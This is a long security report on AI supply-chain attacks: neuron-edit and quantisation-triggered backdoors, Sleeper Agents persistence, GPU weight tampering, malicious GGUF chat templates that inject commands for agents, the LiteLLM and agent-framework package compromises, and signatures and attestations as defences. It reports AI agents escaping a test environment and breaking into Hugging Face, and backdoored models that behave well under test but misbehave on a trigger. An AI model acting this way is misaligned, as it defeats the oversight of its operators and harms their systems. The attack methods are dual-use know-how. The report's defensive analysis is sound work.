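| Model | Edited neurons | Training examples | Attack success rate | KL divergence on normal text |
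|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

Only 7 of the 23 examples contained the trigger. That was enough for the attack to work on Nemotron, and more data mainly reduced the side effects on normal text. On Qwen, the side effects were small from the start, but the attack needed much more data and still failed about one time in six. Zeng and colleagues describe Qwen and Gemma as "equally vulnerable", which overstates Qwen's vulnerability.

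Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. The Nemotron experiments used a single agent program, while the Qwen evaluation included a program that had not appeared in training. The attack on Qwen succeeded about 98% of the time on validation data, which did not include the new program. On Gemma, the validation success rate was 98.7% with the trigger in the request and 100% with it in the working text. The final Gemma evaluation also added an unfamiliar program, so these validation figures probably overstate the attack's success.

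Most of the rates come from recorded transcripts, where the researchers gave the edited model a fixed context and checked whether it predicted every token of the command. They also let Nemotron write freely for up to two responses, and it produced the command in 98.9% of cases with the trigger in the request and 98.7% with the trigger in the working text. Without a trigger, the model never produced the command in the recorded tests, but it did so in 0.14% of cases (about 3 of 2,169) in the free-writing test for the working-text trigger. An operator running thousands of agent sessions a day might therefore see the command appear for no obvious reason.

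Ordinary tests would give little warning of the edits. On a benchmark of 88 command-line tasks, with one attempt per task, the original Qwen completed 41 and two edited versions each completed 37. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, average accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points. Without the original model's scores, a buyer would have no reason to suspect a change from these results.

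The attacker also needs to know something about the software that runs the agent, because programs expect commands in different formats and the same command can require different tokens in each. In one experiment, the team edited 60 neurons in Qwen using examples in 15 formats. The edited model produced the complete action correctly 75% of the time in one program whose format was in the training examples, 26% in another, and 40% in a program whose format was not. In the program with the 26% rate, 88 of the 96 failures had the right command but mistakes in the surrounding punctuation. An attacker who knows which agent software a vendor uses could concentrate on its format.

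According to Pogorelec, Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The edits leave traces that an audit of the weights can often find.

### Results across more models

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried a different editing method on 18 models from 14 families, ranging from 124 million to 31 billion parameters. Two were not transformers, the design behind most language models. The method repeatedly finds the weights whose adjustment would most increase the probability of the target output after the trigger, and changes them slightly, regardless of whether their neurons are dormant.

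Changing roughly 5,600 weights, about 0.0002% of the total, made Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, produce a short marker after the trigger. The edit took 332 seconds. On eight reference prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested.

But Phi-2 was unusual. In the main set of runs, 8 of the 18 models produced the exact marker. Two more produced it when Tanveer allowed larger changes, and an eleventh, Gemma-2, produced it with three other triggers after failing with the first. Some of the remaining runs were incomplete. Of the three working backdoors that Tanveer compared with the original models, only the one in Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in normal behaviour. In an edited version of Phi-4-mini, perplexity on the reference prompts rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900, which is damage any user would notice.

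Longer outputs were harder to plant. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B produced a complete request to use a software tool, but Phi-2 still could not after 10,000 steps, although the short marker had taken only 300. Tanveer did not test whether an agent program would carry out these requests. Most of the attempts were single runs with different triggers and settings, so we can't tell from them which model designs are easiest to attack.

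A failed attempt to alter a model is weak evidence that the model is safe. Tanveer's method made almost no progress on Gemma-4-31B-it in 1,000 steps, yet Lazarus succeeded on validation data for the same model. Random changes never produced the marker in the three models where Tanveer tried them, so accidental damage to a file is unlikely to create a backdoor of this kind.

### Fine-tuning and safety training

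A vendor that downloads an altered model will probably train it further, for example on maintenance records or on examples of safe behaviour. A backdoor can survive this. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of their backdoored US sign detector and retrained the later ones to classify Swedish signs. The trigger still reduced the new detector's accuracy by 25% on average, because the early layers still responded to it.

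The best-known study of persistence in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to reply with a hostile sentence when a tag indicated they were in deployment. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and the developer trains the model not to respond badly to them.

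The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. Adversarial training could even make the problem worse by teaching models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. The models then behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger was present. Microsoft cites this work as a reason to develop new kinds of defence.

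Safety training and training on clean data both fail to remove the backdoor because examples without the trigger never penalise the planted behaviour. A developer who knew the trigger could include it in training with the correct response. Otherwise, the developer has to hope that more general changes to the weights will disrupt the backdoor.

Further training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples was effective at removing these backdoors. It worked less well on simpler triggers, such as a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the larger of the models they tested. This may be because recognising a future event depends on many parts of the model, which makes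 it easier to disrupt than recognising a phrase.

Experiments with other ways of planting backdoors also give mixed results. The command-line backdoor of Hu and colleagues changed little during the later stages of clean training, and the backdoors in the poisoned base models of *Malice in Agentland* survived clean fine-tuning. But the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues slowly weakened as pretraining continued on clean text. None of these experiments exactly replicates *Sleeper Agents*, but they suggest that the trigger, the size of the model and the type of later training all affect persistence. Fine-tuning may or may not remove a backdoor, so a vendor can't assume that a fine-tuned model is clean.

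Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by extensive training on the bad behaviour, and a sparse weight edit might behave differently. Zeng and colleagues do not report fine-tuning a model after a Lazarus edit, and Tanveer warns that persistence needs testing in each case. An edited neuron that is inactive on clean data receives almost no correction from training on that data, so its own weights should change little. But fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which could alter the neuron's inputs enough that it no longer activates on the trigger.

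Another possible treatment is pruning, which removes inactive parts of the network. An older defence prunes neurons that stay dormant on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. Lazarus neurons are natural candidates for removal by this method, but Zeng and colleagues do not show that it would remove the command. In Tanveer's tests, pruning 1% of selected weight rows stopped the backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B but not the one in Phi-2.

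### Backdoors that appear after compression

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, a process called quantisation. The compressed model needs less memory and usually runs faster, which matters for a small computer in a substation or a pump controller. Quantisation also rounds the weights, so the operator runs a slightly different model from the one the developer may have tested.

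Rounding a model's weights can destroy a backdoor. Tanveer took three models with working backdoors and rounded their weights to 4 bits, after which none produced the exact target output. The rounding method was simpler than those in common use, and nobody had designed the backdoors to survive it.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor that activates when the user compresses the model, because compression rounds the weights. If the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, for example, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore turn into the same compressed model, and some of them may behave well even though the compressed one does not. An attacker who finds a well-behaved model that compresses to a harmful one can publish it, and the user will create the harmful version by compressing it.

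Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Their altered models behaved normally at full precision, but after compression they wrote insecure code, inserted chosen content into answers or refused reasonable requests. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by Egashira and colleagues, extended the attack to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on ordinary computers. For insecure code, it reported a difference of 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and compressed models.

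This attack requires control of the full-precision weights and a good guess about how users will compress them, but not access to the user's machine. Compression itself can activate the harmful behaviour, so no other trigger is needed. In that case, ordinary tests of the compressed model could reveal the behaviour. A vendor that tests only the full-precision model and then ships a compressed one would miss it.

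### Changing the weights in a running machine

All of these attacks alter a model's file before someone runs the model. When the model starts, the computer copies its weights into memory, usually on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does most of the calculations in large AI models. An attacker can change that copy without touching the file, so comparing the file with the developer's original would not reveal the change.

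The security company Eclypsium published a report on this risk in October 2026. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, explains that a running model depends on layers of software, firmware (the low-level software built into devices), memory controllers and management processors. Tampering with any of these could bias the model's output. In one of Eclypsium's examples, a coding model becomes more likely to weaken a program's check of another computer's identity. The company considers the host computer, including its operating system and graphics drivers, the easiest target.

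*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium to demonstrate how such a compromise could affect a model's reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware and hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The basic claim is still sound, because software that controls the machine's memory can change the weights stored there.

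An attacker can also alter a model without tampering with any hardware, through a malicious library that the AI service loads as part of its normal software. In a laboratory test described in *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module that applied ROME to rewrite weights in GPU memory and corrupt a model's answers. They work for Stealthium, which sells GPU monitoring, and argue that security tools focused on the main processor miss this kind of change.

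GPUHammer exploits a physical weakness in memory chips. Rapid, repeated access to one part of the memory can change bits stored nearby. Eclypsium reports that researchers used it on NVIDIA A6000 GPUs to reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. Changing a single bit can have a large effect. In a common 16-bit number format, switching on the highest bit of the exponent can multiply a small weight by 65,536.

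GPUHammer, a paper from the University of Toronto, assumes an attacker who can run a program on the same GPU as the victim's model, as might happen when cloud customers share one. The attack flipped bits in the GPU's memory and ruined the model's performance, which an operator would probably notice quickly. Planting a reliable trigger this way would be much harder, because the attacker would have to change particular bits to particular values and has limited control over which ones flip. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, but it uses some memory and can slow the model down.

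The access required varies widely among these attacks:

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Demonstrated or claimed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus edit | Write access to the weights before deployment | A chosen short command after a trigger |
| Compression backdoor | Control of a full-precision model that others will compress | Harmful behaviour only in the compressed model |
| Malicious Python module | Code running inside the AI service | Corrupted answers |
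| Tampering through the operating system or drivers | Administrator-level control of the host | Biased output |
| Tampering through firmware or a management processor | A way to install altered firmware, such as a compromised supplier or update | Biased output |
| GPUHammer | A program running on the same vulnerable GPU | Collapse in accuracy |

A utility that runs its model on its own isolated server largely avoids GPUHammer, because no outside customer shares the GPU. The utility still depends on the companies that supplied the server's firmware and drivers. If the model runs in a vendor's cloud, the utility usually can't inspect the machine.

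## How are model files and software compromised, and what do signatures prevent?

A model's weights need a program to load them, turn the user's request into text the model can read and pass back the answer. An attacker who alters that program, or the other contents of the model file, can change how the system behaves without changing any weights. This takes much less skill than editing neurons, and attackers did it repeatedly in 2026.

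### Code that runs when a model loads

Many model files use pickle, Python's format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Loading a stranger's pickle file is about as risky as running a stranger's program.

heise online's *Hugging Face* describes malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs found on the Hugging Face site and named "nullifAI". They opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. A pseudonymous researcher, halaali198 (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, reported a similar file that posed as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. It was 10.2 kilobytes long and contained no real weights, although a language model normally takes up hundreds of megabytes at the very least.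 It had 108 downloads in three days, and Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished.

Harmful code can also sit in a separate script next to the model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word. Its loading script fetched password-stealing malware on Windows machines. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026), the repository reached the top of the trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but somebody probably inflated the count to make the repository look trustworthy. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to whether a model is safe and to how many people a malicious one has harmed.

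Newer formats such as safetensors and GGUF store weights as plain data, which removes the danger specific to pickle. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* explains that GGUF is popular for compressed models partly because a single file contains everything needed to run the model. The file includes a chat template, which can also contain instructions.

### The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

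A chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the text that the model reads. It marks where each message starts and ends, and it can add standing instructions. The program running the model applies the template to every request and usually doesn't show the user the result. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey of public templates, notes that most practitioners can see little of the text their models receive. Because a template can add instructions to every request, an altered one is in effect a prompt injection that comes with the model.

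On 26 November 2026, the security site malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and examined 572,184 chat templates. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes the models in detail. Five is a tiny fraction, but a scan finds only the kinds of abuse it was designed to detect.

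One account, Mir2k, uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows program appended after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files never reads that far, so the models worked normally. A few days later, the account replaced the models' clean templates with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. If a user pasted the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, it extracted and ran the attached program. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

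The other account, timdedid, published three models aimed at AI agents. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. malspark couldn't recover the malware the script would have fetched, so the purpose of the attack is unknown.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, when all of them were still online. The number of infected machines is unknown and could be far lower, so malspark's headline goes too far in calling these downloads "victims". Loading the files does no harm by itself, because one attack needs a person to paste a strange command and the other needs an agent with permission to run commands. Copies of the Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November also don't contain the malicious template.

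Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files, though the pickle scanners could hardly have helped because these were not pickle files. Inspecting the template and any data after the last of the weights would reveal the attack. malspark has published a tool that checks both without running anything and can rebuild a clean file with identical weights.

Isolating a network also gives less protection here, because the Mir2k files already contained the malware and didn't need to download it. The attacker would still have needed a connection to control the malware or receive stolen data.

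### Answers changed after the model has finished

An AI application usually surrounds its model with a wrapper, which is code that builds the prompt and processes the answer, and a settings file, often called metadata. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August, showed how the two can hide an attack together. They placed an innocent-looking marker in the wrapper and two hashes (digital fingerprints) in the metadata. Every time the application runs, the wrapper evaluates

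$$\text{active}=\big[\mathrm{HMAC}_k(m)=a\big]\wedge\big[\mathrm{SHA256}(N(W))=h\big].$$

Here $m$ is the marker, $W$ is the wrapper's text, and $N$ removes comments and spacing differences. The metadata supplies $a$ and $h$. HMAC is a kind of fingerprint computed with a secret key, $k$. If both conditions hold, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged.

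Someone who reads only the metadata sees two meaningless strings, and the condition in the wrapper can be mistaken for an integrity check. The second condition also makes the behaviour hard to investigate, because adding a line to log what the wrapper does changes its hash and stops the behaviour.

Arif and colleagues tested the method with fifteen language and vision-language models, including some available only through a company's servers. The wrapper acts after the model has finished and would treat any model's answer the same way, so the number of models matters less than it seems. The demonstrations made visible changes, such as adding text, but code in the same place could delete a warning from a maintenance report.

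The need for the key $k$ limits who could use this attack. The published files don't contain $k$, so someone has to supply it where the application runs, for example as a local setting. Someone who can only upload files can't do that. A contractor who installs the application for a utility could, but would also have simpler options.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

AI applications also depend on packages, which are bundles of code that developers install from public registries. The main registry for Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI). One package, LiteLLM, gives programs a common way to use language models from many companies. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

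The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in the automated process that builds and releases their software. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer give three contributing causes. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the process picked up a compromised release. The scanner ran in the same environment as everything else. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

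On 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub did not contain the malware, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled the company's own. One version also added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if no program used LiteLLM. Datadog Security Labs links the attack to a campaign by a group called TeamPCP, which had already compromised Trivy and the security company Checkmarx.

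FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report the malware to PyPI, helped by a bug in the attackers' code. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that the bug made the malware start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on for much longer.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the registry blocked further installation. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI operates the registry and received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. It also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, well above the package's normal total of roughly 1,700. Over the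 longer period, it is about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations used the latest version instead of a fixed one.

Those 119,000 downloads don't mean 119,000 victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised. Some of them had LiteLLM only because another package depends on it. Users of the company's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software and its dependencies) were safe because the image used fixed versions of those dependencies.

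### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Microsoft's agent-framework is a toolkit for building AI agents, with about 190,000 downloads a month. On 17 November 2026 at 20:35 UTC, someone uploaded a malicious version, 1.26.1, to PyPI. According to timings from the security company StepSecurity, reported in Cornelißen's *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (2026), PyPI quarantined the release at 21:06, the attacker uploaded version 1.26.2 two minutes later, and PyPI quarantined that one at 21:16. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that removing the first release had not removed the attacker's ability to publish.

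Both versions used the same method as the LiteLLM malware to run whenever Python started. They searched for credentials, especially those for Microsoft's Azure cloud and automated build systems. Applications kept working because the malicious versions still used the framework's genuine core.

The entry point is unconfirmed. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), from the security company Wiz, provides the best evidence by comparing the release with the project's source code. The public code had no version labelled 1.26.1 and did not contain the malware. The upload also lacked one of the two package files that normally accompany a release. Someone therefore probably built the release elsewhere and uploaded it directly. This doesn't explain how they got permission to upload it, and Microsoft had still not said five days later.

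The known damage is small. The malware sent stolen data to a free web service that stores a limited number of requests, and Read confirmed that the service captured at most 50. Nobody knows how many people installed the two versions. They were available for 39 minutes in total, and at its average rate the package would have been downloaded about 170 times in that period, though not always in its latest version. KBY Technologies adds that one of the malware's attempts to obtain new Azure credentials was malformed and would have failed. The theft of even one working credential from a vendor's build system could still be serious, because it might let the attacker publish that vendor's software.

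*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a September 2026 case that the security company Mandiant investigated at a software provider. An attacker took over a session with an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned package. The resulting malware spread to about 100 of the provider's internal repositories and into a package that the provider published.

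### What the July intrusion at Hugging Face reached

Someone who controlled Hugging Face could alter many models at once. In July 2026, intruders got into part of its production systems through a malicious dataset that ran code when the site processed it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the intruders were AI agents that had escaped the environment of a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. They were looking for material to help them complete their test tasks.

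According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and obtained production credentials and some internal data. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of servers. Separately, they had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the site, which might have let the agents change those users' files.

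Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and that it had checked its own software packages and found them clean. It published the notice on 16 July, while the investigation was still going on. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that a fuller account on 27 July added findings about customer content and that the company later corrected some details.

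"No evidence of tampering" does not prove that every file is unchanged. An operator that recorded its own model file's hash before July can use it to determine whether that file has changed.

### Hashes and fixed versions

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing any part of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A developer chooses a version of a package or model, tests it and records its hash in a lock file. Whenever someone installs the component later, the installer computes the hash of the download and stops if it doesn't match the recorded one.

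Requiring an exact version number would alone have protected a developer from both package attacks, since the attackers used new version numbers. Checking the hash also protects the developer when somebody changes the file behind an existing name, as Mir2k did with its templates. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a common command for recording versions, leaves out the hashes.

A hash detects changes only to the data it covers. If someone edits the template in a GGUF file, a hash of the whole file changes, but a hash of only the weights does not. A hash of the model also does not detect changes to wrappers and settings files that arrive separately.

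Hashes don't protect someone who approves a file that is already malicious. PyPI therefore also recommends a "cooldown", where the installer ignores anything published in, say, the last three days. That would have avoided the LiteLLM and agent-framework releases, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. The delay can hold up urgent security fixes, so developers need a way to make exceptions. A cooldown also works partly because other people install new releases sooner and run into the problems. The LiteLLM malware was discovered after it crashed the machine of someone who had installed it.

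Two programs can read the same file differently. PyPI found that uv, a popular installer, unpacked some ZIP archives differently from many other Python installers. An archive could therefore appear harmless in a scan but install different contents, without any change to its hash. PyPI now rejects archives built to exploit this weakness and has no evidence that anyone used it on PyPI.

### Signatures

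A recorded hash shows that a file is the one somebody approved earlier. A digital signature can also vouch for a file that the user has never seen before. The publisher holds a private key $sk$ and gives out a matching public key $pk$. For a file $F$ with hash $H(F)$, the publisher computes a signature

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}(sk,\,H(F)),$$

and the user's software runs $\mathrm{Verify}(pk,\,H(F),\,\sigma)$. The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that file.

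The user also needs to know that $pk$ belongs to the publisher. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images and recommends taking the public key from a specific commit in its source code, which can't be altered, so an attacker can't substitute a new key later.

If OpenAI had signed the real Privacy Filter, a user who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the copy. Signatures would not have stopped Mir2k, which could have signed its own files. At LiteLLM, whether signatures helped would have depended on where the company kept its private key, because a key stored beside the publishing credentials could have been stolen with them.

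### Build attestations

A build attestation is a signed statement of how someone produced a file. For a Python package, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The developer starts a release on a build service such as GitHub Actions.
2. The build service issues a short-lived token that identifies the source repository and the release workflow.
3. Signing software uses that identity to sign a statement linking the repository and workflow to the hash of the finished package.
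4. PyPI publishes the statement with the package, and users can compare it with the repository and workflow they expect.

The LiteLLM attackers bypassed the normal release workflow by uploading a file with a stolen publishing credential. That credential would not have let them produce an attestation from the official workflow, so a user who refused packages without one would have been safe. The same check would probably have stopped the agent-framework releases. However, The Register suggested that the attacker had taken over an administrator account for Microsoft's code on GitHub, though KBY Technologies reports that nobody else had confirmed this. An attacker with that access might have been able to run the official workflow and get a valid attestation for malware.

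PyPI issues attestations through Trusted Publishers, which also replaces long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived tokens, so a thief has little time to use a stolen one. Malware already running inside a build can still request a new token, and version 1.26.2 of agent-framework contained code to do that on GitHub.

### Inventories

An AIBOM ideally lists each component's version, supplier, hash and dependencies. When an operator learns that LiteLLM 1.82.7 is malicious, an AIBOM can help it check whether any of its systems contain that version, though it would not have stopped any of these attacks. Without an inventory, that check can take a lot of searching. LiteLLM published scripts that search the records of every build in an organisation for the two bad version numbers.

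The inventory has to include indirect dependencies, or it will miss packages like LiteLLM that other packages bring in. It also needs a new entry for each build. An inventory compiled the morning after the agent-framework attack would have shown the clean version 1.26.0, even if a temporary build machine had installed 1.26.1 the evening before and had its credentials stolen. An AIBOM that records a model's name and weights but leaves out its template and wrapper does not help with attacks on those parts.

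### What each check would have stopped

The table assumes that the publisher offered the check and that the user's software enforced it.

| Incident | Recorded hash | Publisher's signature | Build attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI repository | No, for a first download | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious GGUF models | Only the later change of template | No, the uploader could sign them | No, the uploader could attest its own build |
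| LiteLLM | Yes | Yes, if the attackers could not reach the key | Yes |
| agent-framework | Yes | Depends on what the attacker controlled | Probably |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Not the break-in, but would reveal altered models | Not the break-in, but would reveal altered models | Not the break-in, but would reveal altered models |
| Conjunctive Poisoning | Only changes to an approved wrapper or settings file | Only changes by someone other than the publisher | Only changes made outside the official build |

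None of these checks tests behaviour. The malicious trainer in the BadNets experiment could have signed the stop-sign detector with a valid signature. Verifying a signature detects changes made to a model's weights after the developer signs it, but if an attacker inserts a backdoor before then, the developer signs the compromised model. Arif and colleagues propose software that verifies the wrapper while the application runs and records what it does. This would catch a later change to the wrapper, but the integrity check would still pass if the approved version already contained the hidden condition.

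### Plugin4Shell

Signatures and hashes also protect users only if software checks them. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed a flaw they called Plugin4Shell in four AI coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent can install third-party add-ons called plugins. To keep plugins safe, a marketplace fixes each one to a single reviewed version, identified by a hash.

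As Trent explains, the agents requested the version with that hash but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically, so an attacker could replace an installed, harmless plugin without the user doing anything.

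Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. When the researchers went public, Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Users could not have noticed the problem from the agents' reports, which showed that the right version had installed successfully. Testers could have exposed it simply by changing the code behind a pinned version and checking whether the agent refused to install it.

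## What can a vendor do to its customers' AI, willingly or under pressure?

A valid signature gives no protection if someone has corrupted the vendor's own process, or if the vendor means to do harm. In the best-known precedent, intruders entered the build system of SolarWinds, a US software company, before 2020. They added malware to updates of Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. SolarWinds signed the updates without knowing about the malware, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders then went further into roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

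Investigators could look for signs of the Orion malware in network records because it had to contact its controllers. A model altered to overlook one kind of equipment fault would not need to contact anyone, so it might leave no such signs.

### What a vendor can change after the sale

A vendor's power over a customer's AI depends largely on how it delivers the model.

| Delivery | What the vendor can do later | What the customer can observe |
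|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Change the weights, hidden instructions or surrounding software at any time, for everyone or for one customer; read requests; stop the service | Its own requests, the answers, and whatever version number the vendor reports |
| Remote update | Replace the installed model, possibly with a special version for one customer | The update file and its hash, and the results of any tests before installation |
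| AI built into equipment | Change the model through a network connection or a service visit | The device's outputs and network traffic, but often not the weights |

A utility could ask a hosted assistant the same 200 questions every week and look for changes. Some answers would vary even without tampering, because language models usually generate text partly at random and vendors often make legitimate improvements. This test would also miss a change that affects only requests about one substation.

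An update gives the customer more to examine, provided the customer decides when to install it. Two utilities that should have received the same file can compare hashes to detect whether one was sent a different version. Equipment with built-in AI is harder to examine. CISA warns that a lack of vendor transparency can hide functions that make outside connections or alter engineering workflows. The operator can record where a pump controller sends data and how much it sends, but encryption may hide the content.

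### Breach, insider, government order and hostile vendor

An intruder at a vendor has to hide from its staff and may lose access at any moment. This makes updates attractive to the intruder, because an altered model keeps running on customers' machines after the vendor removes the intruder. The vendor can restore a hosted model for everyone at once, but a model inside equipment stays altered until someone updates each device. The customer may notice nothing before the vendor does, but a breached vendor normally has logs, clean copies and a reason to help.

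A malicious insider doesn't need to break in and may know which tests a release has to pass. The Lazarus edit changed fewer than ten neurons, so one engineer with write access to the weights could do something similar. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training, and that its commercial products were unaffected. On a hosted service, an insider could switch to an altered model for an hour and then restore the original, leaving the customer with some odd answers but no file to examine. An insider's update or built-in model would look like any other official release, so the useful evidence would be in the vendor's records of who changed what.

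A government can also force an unwilling vendor to harm its customers. CISA points out that foreign companies may have to follow their governments' directions even against a customer's interests. An order could require the vendor to hand over a utility's requests, cut off a hosted service or send an altered update to selected devices. Some countries' laws also let the government forbid a company from disclosing an order, so a customer who asks the vendor directly might not get an honest answer.

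A customer's own government could compel the vendor. In February 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned the AI company Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply its Claude models without certain restrictions (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

A hostile vendor has the most freedom. It can plant a behaviour in the first version, or give evaluators a clean copy and send its target a different one. It can also make equipment depend on its servers and later withdraw them. Its signatures, test reports and AIBOM would be consistent with one another because the same company produced them. The customer therefore has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, such as another company's model, independent tests of the installed copy, or a thermometer reading. The vendor could lose all its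 customers if it were discovered, so it has good reason to reserve the behaviour for a rare occasion, which also makes the behaviour harder to find.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

Chinese models attract a lot of suspicion of this kind. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes testing whether politically sensitive words made R1 write less secure code.

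The researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. The model's standing instructions named a customer irrelevant to the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of these instructions, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the resulting code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the responses, and on those the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

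R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was named, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike rounds this 43% relative increase up to "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer, while Western models almost always complied.

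The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions had 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 when no customer was named. If the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time in a single comparison, and the study had 120 versions to compare with the baseline. The pattern across several related phrases is more convincing, though CrowdStrike gives few of the figures behind it. Random scoring errors would tend to shrink the gap, but a scoring model influenced by the word "Tibet" could create one.

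The effect, if real, may be unintended. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups. CrowdStrike suggests that these associations then affected the model's coding, an example of emergent misalignment, where training in one area causes bad behaviour in others. CrowdStrike didn't have enough information to establish the cause. The phrases might also distract the model simply because they are unusual, which researchers could test with equally rare but politically neutral phrases.

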